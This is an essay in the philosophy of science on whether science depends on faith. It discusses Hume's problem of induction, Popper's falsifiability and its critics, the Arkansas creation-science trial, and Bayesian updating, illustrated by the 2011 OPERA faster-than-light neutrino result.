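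Sensible people do treat samples that way, but they can do so because they have learned what makes a difference. A pollster worries if her whole sample comes from one city because she knows that opinions vary between cities. A doctor should worry about the dates of her sample because she knows that bacteria evolve resistance. Someone who had learned nothing yet would have no evidence either way about whether the future differs from the past. Goodman's emeralds show why this ignorance can't count in favour of induction. A large sample of observed emeralds is entirely green and also entirely grue. Most possible samples match the population's proportion of green stones, and most match its proportion of grue stones. If many emeralds remain unobserved, this sample cannot match both proportions, and Williams's arithmetic does not show which one it fails to match.

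Ian Hacking found another gap. The arithmetic shows that people who say "my sample matches" will usually be right, but it does not follow that a particular person should believe it of a particular sample. If a coin fresh from the mint lands heads on 14 of 20 tosses, nobody concludes that its chance of landing heads is about 70%, because they already had good reason to think the chance was close to a half. What someone should believe after seeing a sample depends partly on what they thought before. Laplace began by treating every proportion of white balls in an urn as equally probable, so after 100 white balls in a row, the next has a probability of 101/102 of being white. Someone who begins by treating every sequence of colours as equally probable learns nothing about the next ball from those 100, as with the bowls of oatmeal.

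Williams therefore has to assume that a case's date makes no difference unless there is evidence that it does. This assumption is very close to the uniformity principle, and it is faith only in the sense that nobody can prove it. A statistician who makes it about an infection can still plot the cures by year and look for a trend.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003) thinks that all these philosophers have been looking for the wrong thing. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, he compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. They have the same form, but the second is hopeless, while the first is so secure that chemistry textbooks print melting points based on a few samples.

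Chemistry explains the difference, because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that an induction is always justified by some fact about its subject, never by its form. The same few samples of bismuth would have supported a much weaker conclusion before Lavoisier, when chemists could not reliably tell elements from mixtures. Chemists improved their inductions by learning more chemistry, without discovering any new rule of reasoning.

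Norton also argues that no general principle could justify induction. "Nature is uniform" is too vague, as Goodman's emerald example shows, and a principle definite enough to be useful will be wrong somewhere. One of Russell's five postulates ruled out action at a distance, and Norton points out that if induction depended on that postulate, it would be impossible in any universe where things act at a distance.

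With the right background knowledge, the step from one sample to all of them can even become a deduction. Catton, in *The Justification(s) of Induction(s)*, calls such inferences measurements. A chemist may already believe that all pure samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature. If she melts one at 271 °C, she can deduce that the others melt at 271 °C too. The risk of error remains, but it now lies in her belief about elements, which she can investigate. Norton says that elements are only "generally" uniform because some of them, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

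But chemists learned from experience that elements are uniform, so this belief leads to the same regress as Sober's many small assumptions. Norton thinks the regress is harmless because scientists trace it back whenever they explain why they believe something. He leaves open whether the chain ends in "brute facts of experience". *The Impact of Meta-Induction* rejects this defence, arguing that every licensing fact needs an induction to support it, so the justification must run in a circle or go on for ever.

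This seems correct as a complaint about proof. A brute fact about one lump of metal justifies no conclusion about another lump unless it is also a fact about the kind to which both belong. Norton concedes in a footnote that even "the ball is red" presupposes general knowledge, because it puts the ball in a class with countless other things. So the chain never reaches a fact that is free of generalization. Norton later accepted, in *Large-Scale Structure*, that assessing inductions one at a time is not enough.

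Catton replies that the search for the first link is a mistake. Nobody has ever made a first inference from bare observations, since people always interpret what they see using beliefs they already have. This is surely true, but astrologers also had a large stock of beliefs that supported one another. The chemist is better off only if her beliefs are mostly true. Norton says that a fact can license an induction even if the scientist is unaware of it, so on his theory her justification depends partly on what the world is like.

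Salmon objected to postulates that nobody could justify, but Norton's licensing facts can be justified. A chemist has evidence that elements are uniform, and she learned about sulphur by observing it. She can question each of these beliefs, but not all of them at once, so if she has faith in something unprovable, it is in the beliefs taken together.

### What "reasonable" means

P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that asking for a justification of induction rests on a misunderstanding. We can ask whether an act is legal and consult the law for an answer, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult. Similarly, we can ask whether a doctor has good reason to think that penicillin will work, and the answer depends on how many cures she has seen and in how wide a range of patients. But asking whether it is reasonable to rely on induction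 at all is like asking whether it is reasonable to fit one's convictions to the strength of the evidence, which Strawson says is what "being reasonable" means. Wittgenstein similarly replied "If these are not grounds, then what are grounds?" to someone who thought that information about the past could never support a belief about the future.

A legal system can be bad even though it cannot be illegal. Laurence BonJour objected along these lines that people want to know whether the conclusions of induction are likely to be true, and the meaning of "reasonable" cannot settle that. If a community used "reasonable" to mean "in agreement with the oracle", its members would be reasonable by definition when they obeyed the oracle, but one could still ask whether the oracle was usually right. Strawson allowed that whether induction will go on succeeding is a question of fact, separate from whether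 it is rational. Hume could therefore have accepted Strawson's whole argument and still asked whether induction will go on succeeding.

Strawson's argument works better against the charge of faith than against Hume. Lipton described faith as believing something without any good reason for it. A doctor who has seen a thousand varied patients recover has a good reason, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, to expect the next one to recover. Anyone who denies this must mean something stronger by "good reason", such as a reason that would satisfy someone who doubts all induction. By that standard nobody has ever had a good reason to believe anything about the future, and calling a belief faith would no longer distinguish belief with evidence from belief without it.

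### Arguing in a circle

James Van Cleve and David Papineau agree with Hume that defending induction by its past success is circular, but they think this kind of circularity is acceptable. The argument's premise is that most inductions have succeeded, and its conclusion is that most inductions succeed. Induction is only the rule used to get from one to the other, so the argument does not include its conclusion among its premises, which would make it worthless.

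Whether this is good enough depends on what entitles a person to use a rule. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it came from a method that produces mostly true beliefs, and the believer doesn't have to establish this first. A child who recognises her mother's face is justified in believing that her mother has come in, although she has never thought about how reliable face recognition is. If induction is reliable, people who use it have justified beliefs about the future, and one of those beliefs can be that induction is reliable. A reliabilist therefore rejects Hume's last premise, that justification requires a chain of reasoning.

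Salmon showed that one can defend an absurd rule in the same way. Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. It has a terrible record, but someone who follows the rule can argue that since counter-inductions have usually failed, they will succeed from now on. This argument has a true premise and relies only on the rule it defends, just like the argument for induction. For Schurz, this shows that such circular arguments are worthless. Nor is it impossible for counter-induction to work. In the endless sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, someone who always predicts whichever digit has been more frequent so far, and predicts 1 in a tie, is wrong every time, so someone who always predicts the opposite is right every time. (A less simple-minded inductive reasoner would notice the alternation and do just as well.)

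The two defences differ, however, because people can defend induction in this way only when it has been succeeding, and counter-induction only when it has been failing. If counter-induction had always worked, anyone who applied it to its own record would have to conclude that it was about to fail. For an inductive reasoner, a record of mostly wrong inductions would have been a reason to distrust induction. None of this will persuade a committed counter-inductivist, who finds a bad record encouraging. Papineau admits that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It tests whether people who already trust induction have consistent beliefs, and they could have failed that test.

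A more serious complaint about reliabilism is that it shows only that beliefs based on induction are justified if nature is regular enough. People have only the past record to go on and cannot tell from it whether nature will stay regular enough, so they are still assuming something they cannot prove. But on this view it doesn't follow that they believe more than their evidence supports, because how much it supports depends on whether induction is reliable, not on whether anyone has proved that it is. To conclude from this assumption that they believe without evidence, Davies would have to show that induction is unreliable. He plainly does not think it is, since he expects heat to go on flowing from hot to cold.

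Religious believers can use this kind of defence too. Plantinga's account of a special faculty for knowing God also rests on a conditional, that the faculty works if God exists, so a scientist who defends induction with a conditional can't dismiss his account merely for resting on one. She can say that induction has a long record of successful predictions, which believers and unbelievers both acknowledge, whereas they disagree about whether Plantinga's faculty has produced any true beliefs. She would need induction to treat that record as a reason to trust induction in future, but Plantinga relies on induction too, so she would not be assuming anything he rejects.

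## Does falsifiability separate science from faith?

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hume that nobody can justify induction, but he thought science could do without it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he argued that scientists guess at the laws of nature and then try to prove their guesses wrong. On this account, they don't need faith that the future will resemble the past, because they draw no conclusions about the future from the past.

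### One black swan

No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, since the next one could be black. But a single black swan proves that not all swans are white, and this inference is deductive, so it does not rely on induction. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, whether or not anyone ever makes that observation. "Penicillin kills streptococcus" is falsifiable because streptococcus could keep growing in a dish of penicillin, even if it never does.

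Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from everything else. As a young man in Vienna, he noticed a contrast between the theories of Albert Einstein and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that light grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found that he was wrong. Popper thought no observation could refute Adler's theory in this way. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life to save the child. Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A theory that fits any behavior does not predict how people will act.

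Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, or even false. "There is a black swan somewhere" is unfalsifiable, because nobody can search everywhere, and it is true. If a religious doctrine is unfalsifiable, then by Popper's criterion it isn't science, but it could still be true. (Antony Flew later turned a similar demand against religious belief itself.)

A theory that survives attempts to refute it gains what Popper called corroboration, a report on how well it has stood up to tests so far. Severe tests count most, and a test is severe if the predicted result would be unlikely without the theory. The eclipse corroborated Einstein's theory far more than falling apples did, because Newton's theory also predicts that apples fall.

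Popper denied that corroboration makes a theory probable. One of his arguments was that scientists prefer theories with more content, and the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. The claim that penicillin kills streptococcus in dishes, people and horses cannot be more probable than the claim that it does so in dishes. Someone who only wanted to be right would claim as little as possible. This shows that scientists want more than probability, but a theory that starts out improbable might still become probable as it passes tests.

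To rule that out, Popper also argued that the probability of any universal law is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. A law covers infinitely many cases. If each case has some chance of violating the law, independently of the others, the chance that none does is zero. But treating the cases as independent means assuming that a thousand dead cultures are no evidence about the next one. The same assumption made learning impossible in the oatmeal example, and Popper gave no good reason to start from it.

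### Which theory should a doctor act on?

Salmon objected in 1981 that people also use theories to decide what to do. A doctor with a feverish patient has to choose between penicillin and an untested herbal tea. Corroboration is a record of how penicillin has done in the past. If she takes this record as a reason to expect penicillin to work today, she is using induction. If she doesn't, Popper has given her no reason to prefer it to the tea.

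Popper had discussed this problem in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He said it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, because nothing could be more rational than following the outcome of a critical discussion. But he insisted that nobody has good reasons to expect the choice to succeed. His follower David Miller developed this reply, arguing that people don't need reasons in favour of a proposal, only an absence of good objections.

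This lets the doctor reject treatments that have failed, but nobody has tried the tea, so it hasn't failed. Nor has anyone refuted the theory that penicillin kills streptococcus until Friday and feeds it afterwards, which has passed every test that the ordinary theory has passed. A Popperian can propose waiting until Friday to test it, but the patient can't wait. It isn't even clear that the doctor should ignore refuted theories. Physicists regard Newton's mechanics as refuted, but engineers still use it to build bridges because it has been accurate for objects like bridges and they expect it to remain so.

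Popper therefore avoids the charge of faith in induction, because a scientist who only conjectures and tests doesn't have to assume that nature is regular. But such a scientist cannot tell anyone that a medicine will probably work. Most scientists do say such things, and when they do, they rely on induction as much as Hume thought they did.

### Blaming the dish

Refutation is also less simple than the swan makes it look. Suppose a microbiologist tests the theory that penicillin kills streptococcus (T) by adding some to a culture. She predicts that the colonies will die (O), but the theory alone doesn't imply this. She also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example that the bottle contains penicillin (A₁), that the bacteria are streptococcus (A₂) and that nobody contaminated the dish afterwards (A₃). If the colonies survive, her reasoning runs as follows, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or",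 ¬ means "not" and → means "implies":

(T ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃) → O

¬O

Therefore ¬(T ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃), which is equivalent to ¬T ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ ¬A₃

She can deduce that at least one of the four is false, but not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. He thought that experimenters have to use good sense to decide what is wrong. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, so the man who blames one dish and then the next makes no logical error.

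Popper knew this, and distinguished falsifiability from falsification. Falsifiability is a logical relation between a claim and a possible observation report. Falsification is something people do, and it requires them to decide which reports to accept and which assumptions to trust. His rule for those decisions was that scientists may rescue a theory with a new assumption only if the assumption can itself be tested. A chemist can test the claim that the bottle was mislabelled by analysing its contents. But if someone says that penicillin doesn't work when sceptics are watching, and that it can tell who is secretly a sceptic, no failure can count against their claim that it works.

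### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice tried to rescue Newton's theory of gravity by adding an unseen planet. By the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from the path they had calculated. They could have concluded that Newton was wrong, but they had also assumed that the known bodies were the only ones pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier dropped that assumption and worked out where another planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope at the spot and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of Le Verrier's position. John Couch Adams had made similar calculations in England.

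Newton's theory also failed to predict Mercury's orbit exactly. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier showed that it shifts faster than the theory predicts. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, which is less than one degree in 8,000 years. Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and a country doctor reported seeing a small planet cross the sun. The planet was named Vulcan, but nobody could find it again. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law instead. The law says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall found that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. Within about ten years, studies of the moon had ruled this out. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity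 accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet or an adjusted exponent.

Le Verrier's predictions of Neptune and Vulcan both meet Popper's criterion, because astronomers could look for each planet. He made the same kind of guess both times, and had better grounds for the second, since the first had worked. He could not have known in advance which guess was right. Astronomers also kept Newton's theory during the 56 years between Le Verrier's announcement of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and Einstein's explanation of it. Calling this resistance to counter-evidence would be harsh, since the discrepancy was tiny, the theory had succeeded almost everywhere else, and nobody had a better one.

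Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked with Popper in London, concluded that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which scientists agree to protect by adjusting everything around it. A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that others have already discovered. The prediction of Neptune was progress for the Newtonians, but Hall's exponent was not, because he chose it to fit Mercury's orbit and it failed when other astronomers applied it to the moon.

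Lakatos thus allows scientists to decide in advance which part of a theory they won't blame, which looks a lot like faith. The decision works out only if the programme keeps making successful predictions, but he could not say how long to wait for them. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the weights of all atoms are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute him until physicists discovered in the next century that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Someone who stuck with Prout in 1890 was therefore backing a failing programme that later recovered. Lakatos thought this could be rational as long as people admitted that the programme was failing. Paul Feyerabend complained that such a standard forbids nothing, which is hard to answer if the standard is meant to advise individual scientists. The complaint is less damaging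 if Lakatos meant only to assess how well programmes were doing, since Prout's was clearly doing badly in 1890.

### Claims that no observation contradicts

Much of science consists of statistical claims, which are not strictly falsifiable. If penicillin cures 90% of throat infections, 50 failures in a row are still possible, though extremely unlikely. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat such unlikely results as if the theory had ruled them out. But they still have to decide how unlikely a result must be to count as a refutation, and a trial that doesn't refute a claim may still be weak evidence for it.

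The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it was. Suppose the claim is that penicillin cures more than 80% of infections, and in a trial it cures nine of ten patients. If the true rate were exactly 80%, a trial of that size would still produce nine or more cures about 38% of the time, so the claim has not passed a severe test. If penicillin instead cured 90 of 100 patients, the claim would have passed one, because a true rate of 80% would produce that many cures in fewer than one trial in a hundred. But those 90 cures would be poor evidence that the rate is above 89%, because a true rate of exactly 89% would produce at least 90 cures in about 45% of such trials.

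Unlike Popper, Mayo holds that a claim gains evidence in its favour by passing a severe test. A doctor who is sure from those 100 patients that the rate exceeds 80% goes only slightly beyond her evidence, but being equally sure that it exceeds 89% would go far beyond it. Mayo's critics object that she leaves out how plausible the claim was before the trial, so an absurd claim could pass a severe test by luck and seem well supported. Her calculations also need auxiliary assumptions, such as that one patient's recovery doesn't affect another's. She replies that investigators can test these assumptions separately. They can test each one, but an investigator who expects next year's patients to resemble this year's still faces Hume's problem of induction.

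### The expert who knows nothing

A falsifiable theory can pass every test and still be worthless. In *Falsifiability*, the economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved that someone who knows nothing about a subject can produce falsifiable theories that will almost certainly survive testing. In their model, Alice wants to predict an endless series of events, and Bob offers her a theory. She can't tell whether he is an expert or a fraud. She follows Popper's advice and pays a small reward only if the theory is falsifiable. Here, that means that whatever has happened so far, the theory gives some possible continuation a probability of zero. If one of those continuations happens, Bob pays a large fine.

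Bob judges every plan by the worst that could happen. If he chose a theory himself, he would imagine the events that refute it and turn Alice down. But he can choose his theory at random. Suppose Alice is going to draw one ball from an urn, there are 100 possible colours, and Bob has to name a colour that she cannot draw. If he picks a colour at random, then whatever she draws, the chance that it matches his pick is 1 in 100, so he expects to gain as long as the fine is less than 100 times the reward.

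When the series of observations is endless, Bob needs a more elaborate lottery to choose his theory. Suppose Alice tosses a coin forever. Bob writes down a random ten-toss sequence of heads and tails and predicts that the first ten tosses will not match it. He does the same for the next eleven tosses, then the next twelve, and so on. His theory is falsifiable at every stage because there is always another forbidden sequence ahead. Whatever sequence the coin produces, the chance of a match is 1 in 1,024 for the first block and halves with each block after that, so the chance that any block ever matches is less than 1 in 512. If Alice sets the fine at more than 512 times the reward, Bob can make a match less likely by starting with longer blocks.

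Most of the assumptions favour Alice. She has unlimited data and can make the fine as large as she likes, Bob minds a fine in the distant future as much as one tomorrow, and he cannot revise his theory once he has announced it. Olszewski and Sandroni chose these extremes so that their result would also hold in milder conditions. But Alice has no view about which theories are plausible, and she accepts any falsifiable theory, however little it rules out. Popper would have told her to demand a bolder one. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this doesn't help in the case of the urn. Alice could insist that Bob rule out 50 colours, but to attract real experts she has to pay enough for one to accept even when all 100 colours are equally common, and a guesser will accept that payment too.

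They also found a contract that does keep Bob away if he is ignorant. Suppose the events are sightings of swans. Alice pays Bob 0.1 for any theory. She uses the theory to calculate a number m large enough that, if the theory is right, there is at most a 1% chance of seeing m or more white swans in a row from the start and then one of another colour. If that happens, Bob loses 1. An expert who reports the true probabilities expects to gain at least 0.09. An ignorant pessimist worries about the worst case. However he picks a theory at random, there is some run of white swans that is at least m swans long for at least 90% of the theories he might pick. If a black swan follows that run, he can expect to lose at least 0.8. So refutation can expose a fraud, but only if Alice counts results that are improbable under the theory as well as those that are impossible. The contract also depends heavily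 on Bob's pessimism, since he would have nothing to fear from most sequences of swans.

Another solution is to restrict the theories an expert may offer. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers theories that describe processes people can learn about from data. The expert has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A real expert passes this test and an ignorant one cannot cheat it, but no such test exists if the expert may offer any theory. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, Alice needs to assume something about the world before she can learn much from events.

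Real scientists would probably catch Bob sooner, by asking him why those particular sequences of heads and tails are impossible. In the model, a theory consists only of its predictions, so he never has to explain them. But the theorem shows that a falsifiable theory with a clean record doesn't establish that its author has any evidence. If Bob came to believe his own theory, he would have faith in the sense of believing beyond the evidence, even though the theory satisfies Popper's criterion.

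### Creation science on trial

In 1981 the state of Arkansas passed Act 590, which required schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to creation science. The Act defined creation science to include the sudden creation of the universe from nothing, a worldwide flood and a relatively recent origin for the earth. The plaintiffs who challenged it included many local religious leaders, and the first of them, William McLean, was a Methodist minister, so the case was not a contest between science and religion. In *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982), Judge William Overton of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas struck the Act down as an establishment of religion.

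Overton listed five essential characteristics of science: it is guided by natural law, it explains things by natural law, it can be tested against observation, its conclusions are tentative, and it is falsifiable. He ruled that creation from nothing was neither testable nor falsifiable. He also criticized creationists' methods. The Creation Research Society required its members to affirm that Genesis was historically and scientifically true, and Overton wrote that a method is not scientific if its users start with a conclusion and "refuse to change it regardless of the evidence". When the state's lawyers argued that life was too improbable to have arisen by chance, he replied that it would take "a leap of faith" to get from that claim to a worldwide flood and a young earth.

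Overton's list conflates falsifiability, which depends on what a claim says, with tentativeness, which depends on the person who holds it. An astronomer may believe that there is life somewhere else in the universe. No observation could contradict this, because there will always be somewhere she hasn't looked, but she might well give up the belief after surveying enough lifeless planets. The claim that the earth is less than 20,000 years old is falsifiable, yet some people would keep believing it no matter what the evidence showed.

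The philosopher Michael Ruse, whose testimony Overton followed, had treated them as separate characteristics but did not always keep them apart. In testimony reprinted in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* (Ruse, 2021), he illustrated falsifiability by saying that evolutionary theory would be in trouble if someone found many mammals in very old rocks, then none for what scientists take to be billions of years, and then mammals again. He contrasted this with a believer who says that God is love, sees a terrible accident and still says that nothing will make him give this up. The first example concerns what a theory rules out, but the second concerns one believer's determination, and other people do sometimes lose their faith after a terrible accident. When a lawyer asked whether creation science was falsifiable, Ruse said no, because there was basically nothing that creation scientists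 "couldn't fit in", according to the transcript in the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project.

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the verdict was right but that Overton had reached it "for all the wrong reasons". He pointed out that creationists make many testable claims about the age of the earth and the flood, which scientists have tested and found false. Calling these claims untestable gives up the best argument against them. He also denied that creationists never change their minds, since they had modified their views during the twentieth century in response to criticism. Laudan thought the question was whether the evidence supports evolution better than creationism, and that answering it would settle what to teach.

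Ruse replied that the American Constitution forbids schools to teach religion but doesn't forbid them to teach bad science, so the court had to decide which of the two creationism was. He also argued that we can't tell from the words alone whether a claim is falsifiable. "The earth is flat" is falsifiable if the speaker accepts evidence against it, such as ships whose masts appear first over the horizon. If he holds it for religious reasons whatever happens, and dismisses the ships as an optical illusion, his position is unfalsifiable. Ruse said the same of creationists and the flood.

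The legal argument is weaker than it looks. In *Creationism on Trial*, the philosopher Graham Oppy notes that Overton had two other grounds for his decision: the Act's purpose was religious, and it would entangle the state with religion. Neither depends on a definition of science. The remaining ground was that the Act's main effect would be to advance religion. That would hold even if creation science were merely bad science, because teaching bad science does not advance science. Oppy thinks this is roughly what Overton meant, and that he was describing good scientific practice rather than defining science. This reading makes better sense of the ruling, in which Overton complains, for example, that the claim of separate ancestry for humans and apes refers to no scientific fact.

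Ruse also argues that a claim becomes unfalsifiable when someone refuses to give it up. By that standard, a biologist who would never give up evolution turns it into religion, at least when he talks about it. Ruse (1982) has a better answer in *Creation-Science is Not Science*, where he admits that some individual scientists are stubborn but says that scientists as a group do give up failed theories, as geologists had recently done when they accepted that continents move. The Creation Research Society has made it much harder for its members as a group to do this, because they must affirm the conclusion before they join. That is a fair criticism, and it doesn't depend on claiming that the flood is untestable. Dolby reaches a similar view in *Science and Pseudo-Science*. He finds that the usual criteria do not clearly exclude creation science, which resembles respectable eighteenth-century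 science, but he criticizes its defenders for not admitting how tentative it is.

In 2005 another federal court ruled that intelligent design, a successor to creation science, was a disguised religious view. Pennock (2009), in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?*, describes how creationists now cite Laudan's criticism to argue that nobody may legitimately distinguish science from religion, although Laudan himself thought creationist claims were false.

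If faith means resisting counter-evidence, falsifiability cannot separate science from faith, because only a falsifiable claim can have counter-evidence to resist. Ruse contrasts scientists with Catholics, whom he calls dogmatic for believing that bread becomes the body of Christ whatever experiments on the bread may show. But the doctrine says that the bread will look and taste the same afterwards, so a Catholic who is unmoved by a chemical analysis is not ignoring evidence against it. Someone who believes in a recent worldwide flood does have evidence to ignore, and so does a bacteriologist who believes penicillin will kill cultures that keep surviving it. Ruse told the court that scientists don't have to question their basic principles "every Monday morning", as long as they are prepared to say at some point that "enough is enough". He didn't say how much contrary evidence that would take.

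## How can a belief be both confident and open to revision?

How much a scientist should change her mind in response to contrary evidence depends on how sure she was beforehand and how strong the evidence is. Bayes' theorem combines the two. Using it, she can be almost certain of a claim and still say what evidence would make her give it up.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy detected neutrinos (particles that pass easily through rock) sent from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos were arriving sooner than light would have. CERN Courier gave the difference as 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), with a combined uncertainty of about 10. *The Phantom of the OPERA* (2011) puts the significance at six sigma, meaning random error would produce so large a gap only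 about once in a billion experiments. But according to Einstein's theory of relativity, neutrinos cannot outrun light, and physicists generally suspected a mistake.

A critic could call this faith in Einstein. To see why it wasn't, it helps to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula follows from the more familiar version of the theorem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* derives from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E,

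P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The same equation holds for "not H", and dividing one by the other cancels P(E).

Suppose a physicist gave odds of one to a million that neutrinos can travel faster than light, and that the OPERA result was 100 times more probable if they can than if they can't. She multiplies her original odds by 100 to get new odds of one to ten thousand. She has taken the result seriously by raising her odds, but she still thinks it is almost certainly wrong.

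These figures are only illustrative. The likelihood ratio is set at 100, even though random error would produce such a result once in a billion times, because the main rival explanation is an undetected equipment fault. If about one experiment of this difficulty in a hundred has a fault that makes particles seem early, the result has a probability of about 1% even if nothing travels faster than light. The likelihood ratio then cannot be more than about 100, however many neutrinos the team counts. By the same arithmetic, the physicist's credence that the equipment has such a fault rises from 1% to about 99.99%, which gives her an excellent reason to check the cables.

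The low prior was based on earlier evidence. In 1987, detectors picked up neutrinos from a star that had exploded about 168,000 light years away. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived only a few hours before it. This evidence was not quite conclusive, because they had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* also mentioned many other searches for deviations from Einstein's theory, none of which had found any.

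Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would have brought the physicist's odds to even, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. A fourth would have made her 99% sure that neutrinos can outrun light. But the results have to be independent. In November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, to learn more precisely when each neutrino had set out, and the neutrinos still arrived early. This ruled out one kind of mistake. If that kind accounted for half of the possible faults, the rerun should have doubled the physicist's odds, to one in five thousand. It should not have multiplied them by another 100, because the team used the same clock both times.

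In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) trace the problem to the clock. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to a clock underground. Someone had not plugged in a cable properly, so less light reached the clock, which took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each signal. This made the clock run late, so the neutrinos seemed early. An oscillator that ran slightly too fast had partly offset this error. With both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is less than the uncertainty.

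The team also had separate evidence of when the fault began. Some particles from cosmic rays pass through OPERA and then through another detector 160 m away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back when technicians reconnected the cable in December 2011. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had also measured seven neutrinos from the same beam, all travelling at the speed of light. By June 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso had found the same speed. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said that this was "what we all expected deep down".

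In September Bertolucci had said that the result, if confirmed, "might change our view of physics", and CERN ran its beam again so that other experiments could test it. The investigation therefore seems to have been more than a formality, though his later remark could make it sound like one. Even so, the team would probably not have looked so hard for a loose cable if the neutrinos had arrived on time. Bayes' theorem justifies checking surprising results more carefully, since they are more likely to come from a fault, but scientists who check only those will miss the faults that happen to give the expected answer.

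### Confident people can expect to be surprised

A person can be highly confident and still open to evidence. The physicist who gave odds of a million to one against faster-than-light neutrinos could say in advance that four independent results would convince her. Someone who started at a trillion to one against would change his mind more slowly, needing seven such results to be equally convinced.

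Being confident in a belief commits a person to becoming less confident if the evidence goes against it. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.9 that penicillin will kill the strain infecting her patient, and she sends a sample to a laboratory. If penicillin kills that strain, there is a 95% chance that the dish will clear. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that the dish will clear. A clear dish should then raise her credence to 0.994, and a cloudy one should lower it to 0.32. She thinks the dish has an 86% chance of clearing, so she will probably gain a little confidence but may lose a lot. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible credences average exactly 0.9. This average always equals the starting credence, so anyone who reasons by Bayes' theorem and counts a result as support for a claim must count its absence, at least slightly, against the claim.

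A person can therefore be dogmatic without being certain. If a man thinks a cloudy dish is just as likely whether penicillin works or not, his likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of cloudy dishes will leave his credence at 0.9. That is reasonable if he knows the laboratory is hopelessly unreliable. But if he decides this only when the dish is cloudy, he counts clear dishes as evidence but ignores cloudy ones, so the average of his possible credences after the test is higher than 0.9. Resistance to counter-evidence usually takes this form in practice. His mistake is in how he weighs the evidence, since he started out no more confident than the doctor.

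### Certainty that no evidence can lower

A credence of exactly 1 behaves differently from 0.999999. If H has a credence of 1, then "not H" has a credence of 0, and for any evidence that H allows to be possible,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 1 / [P(E | H) × 1 + P(E | not H) × 0] = 1.

The evidence can be a billion times more probable if H is false, and it makes no difference, because a billion times zero is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people never to give a credence of 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". (Both sides in that quarrel were devout, so Cromwell can hardly have thought that faith required certainty about everything.)

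*Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's argument for a similar principle. Someone who starts with a credence of 0 in a proposition and learns only by conditioning (updating by Bayes' theorem) would "stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. This gives a formal model of dogmatism that applies to any subject. Under this model, a biologist with a credence of 1 in evolution is dogmatic, but a Christian with a credence of 0.99 in the resurrection is not.

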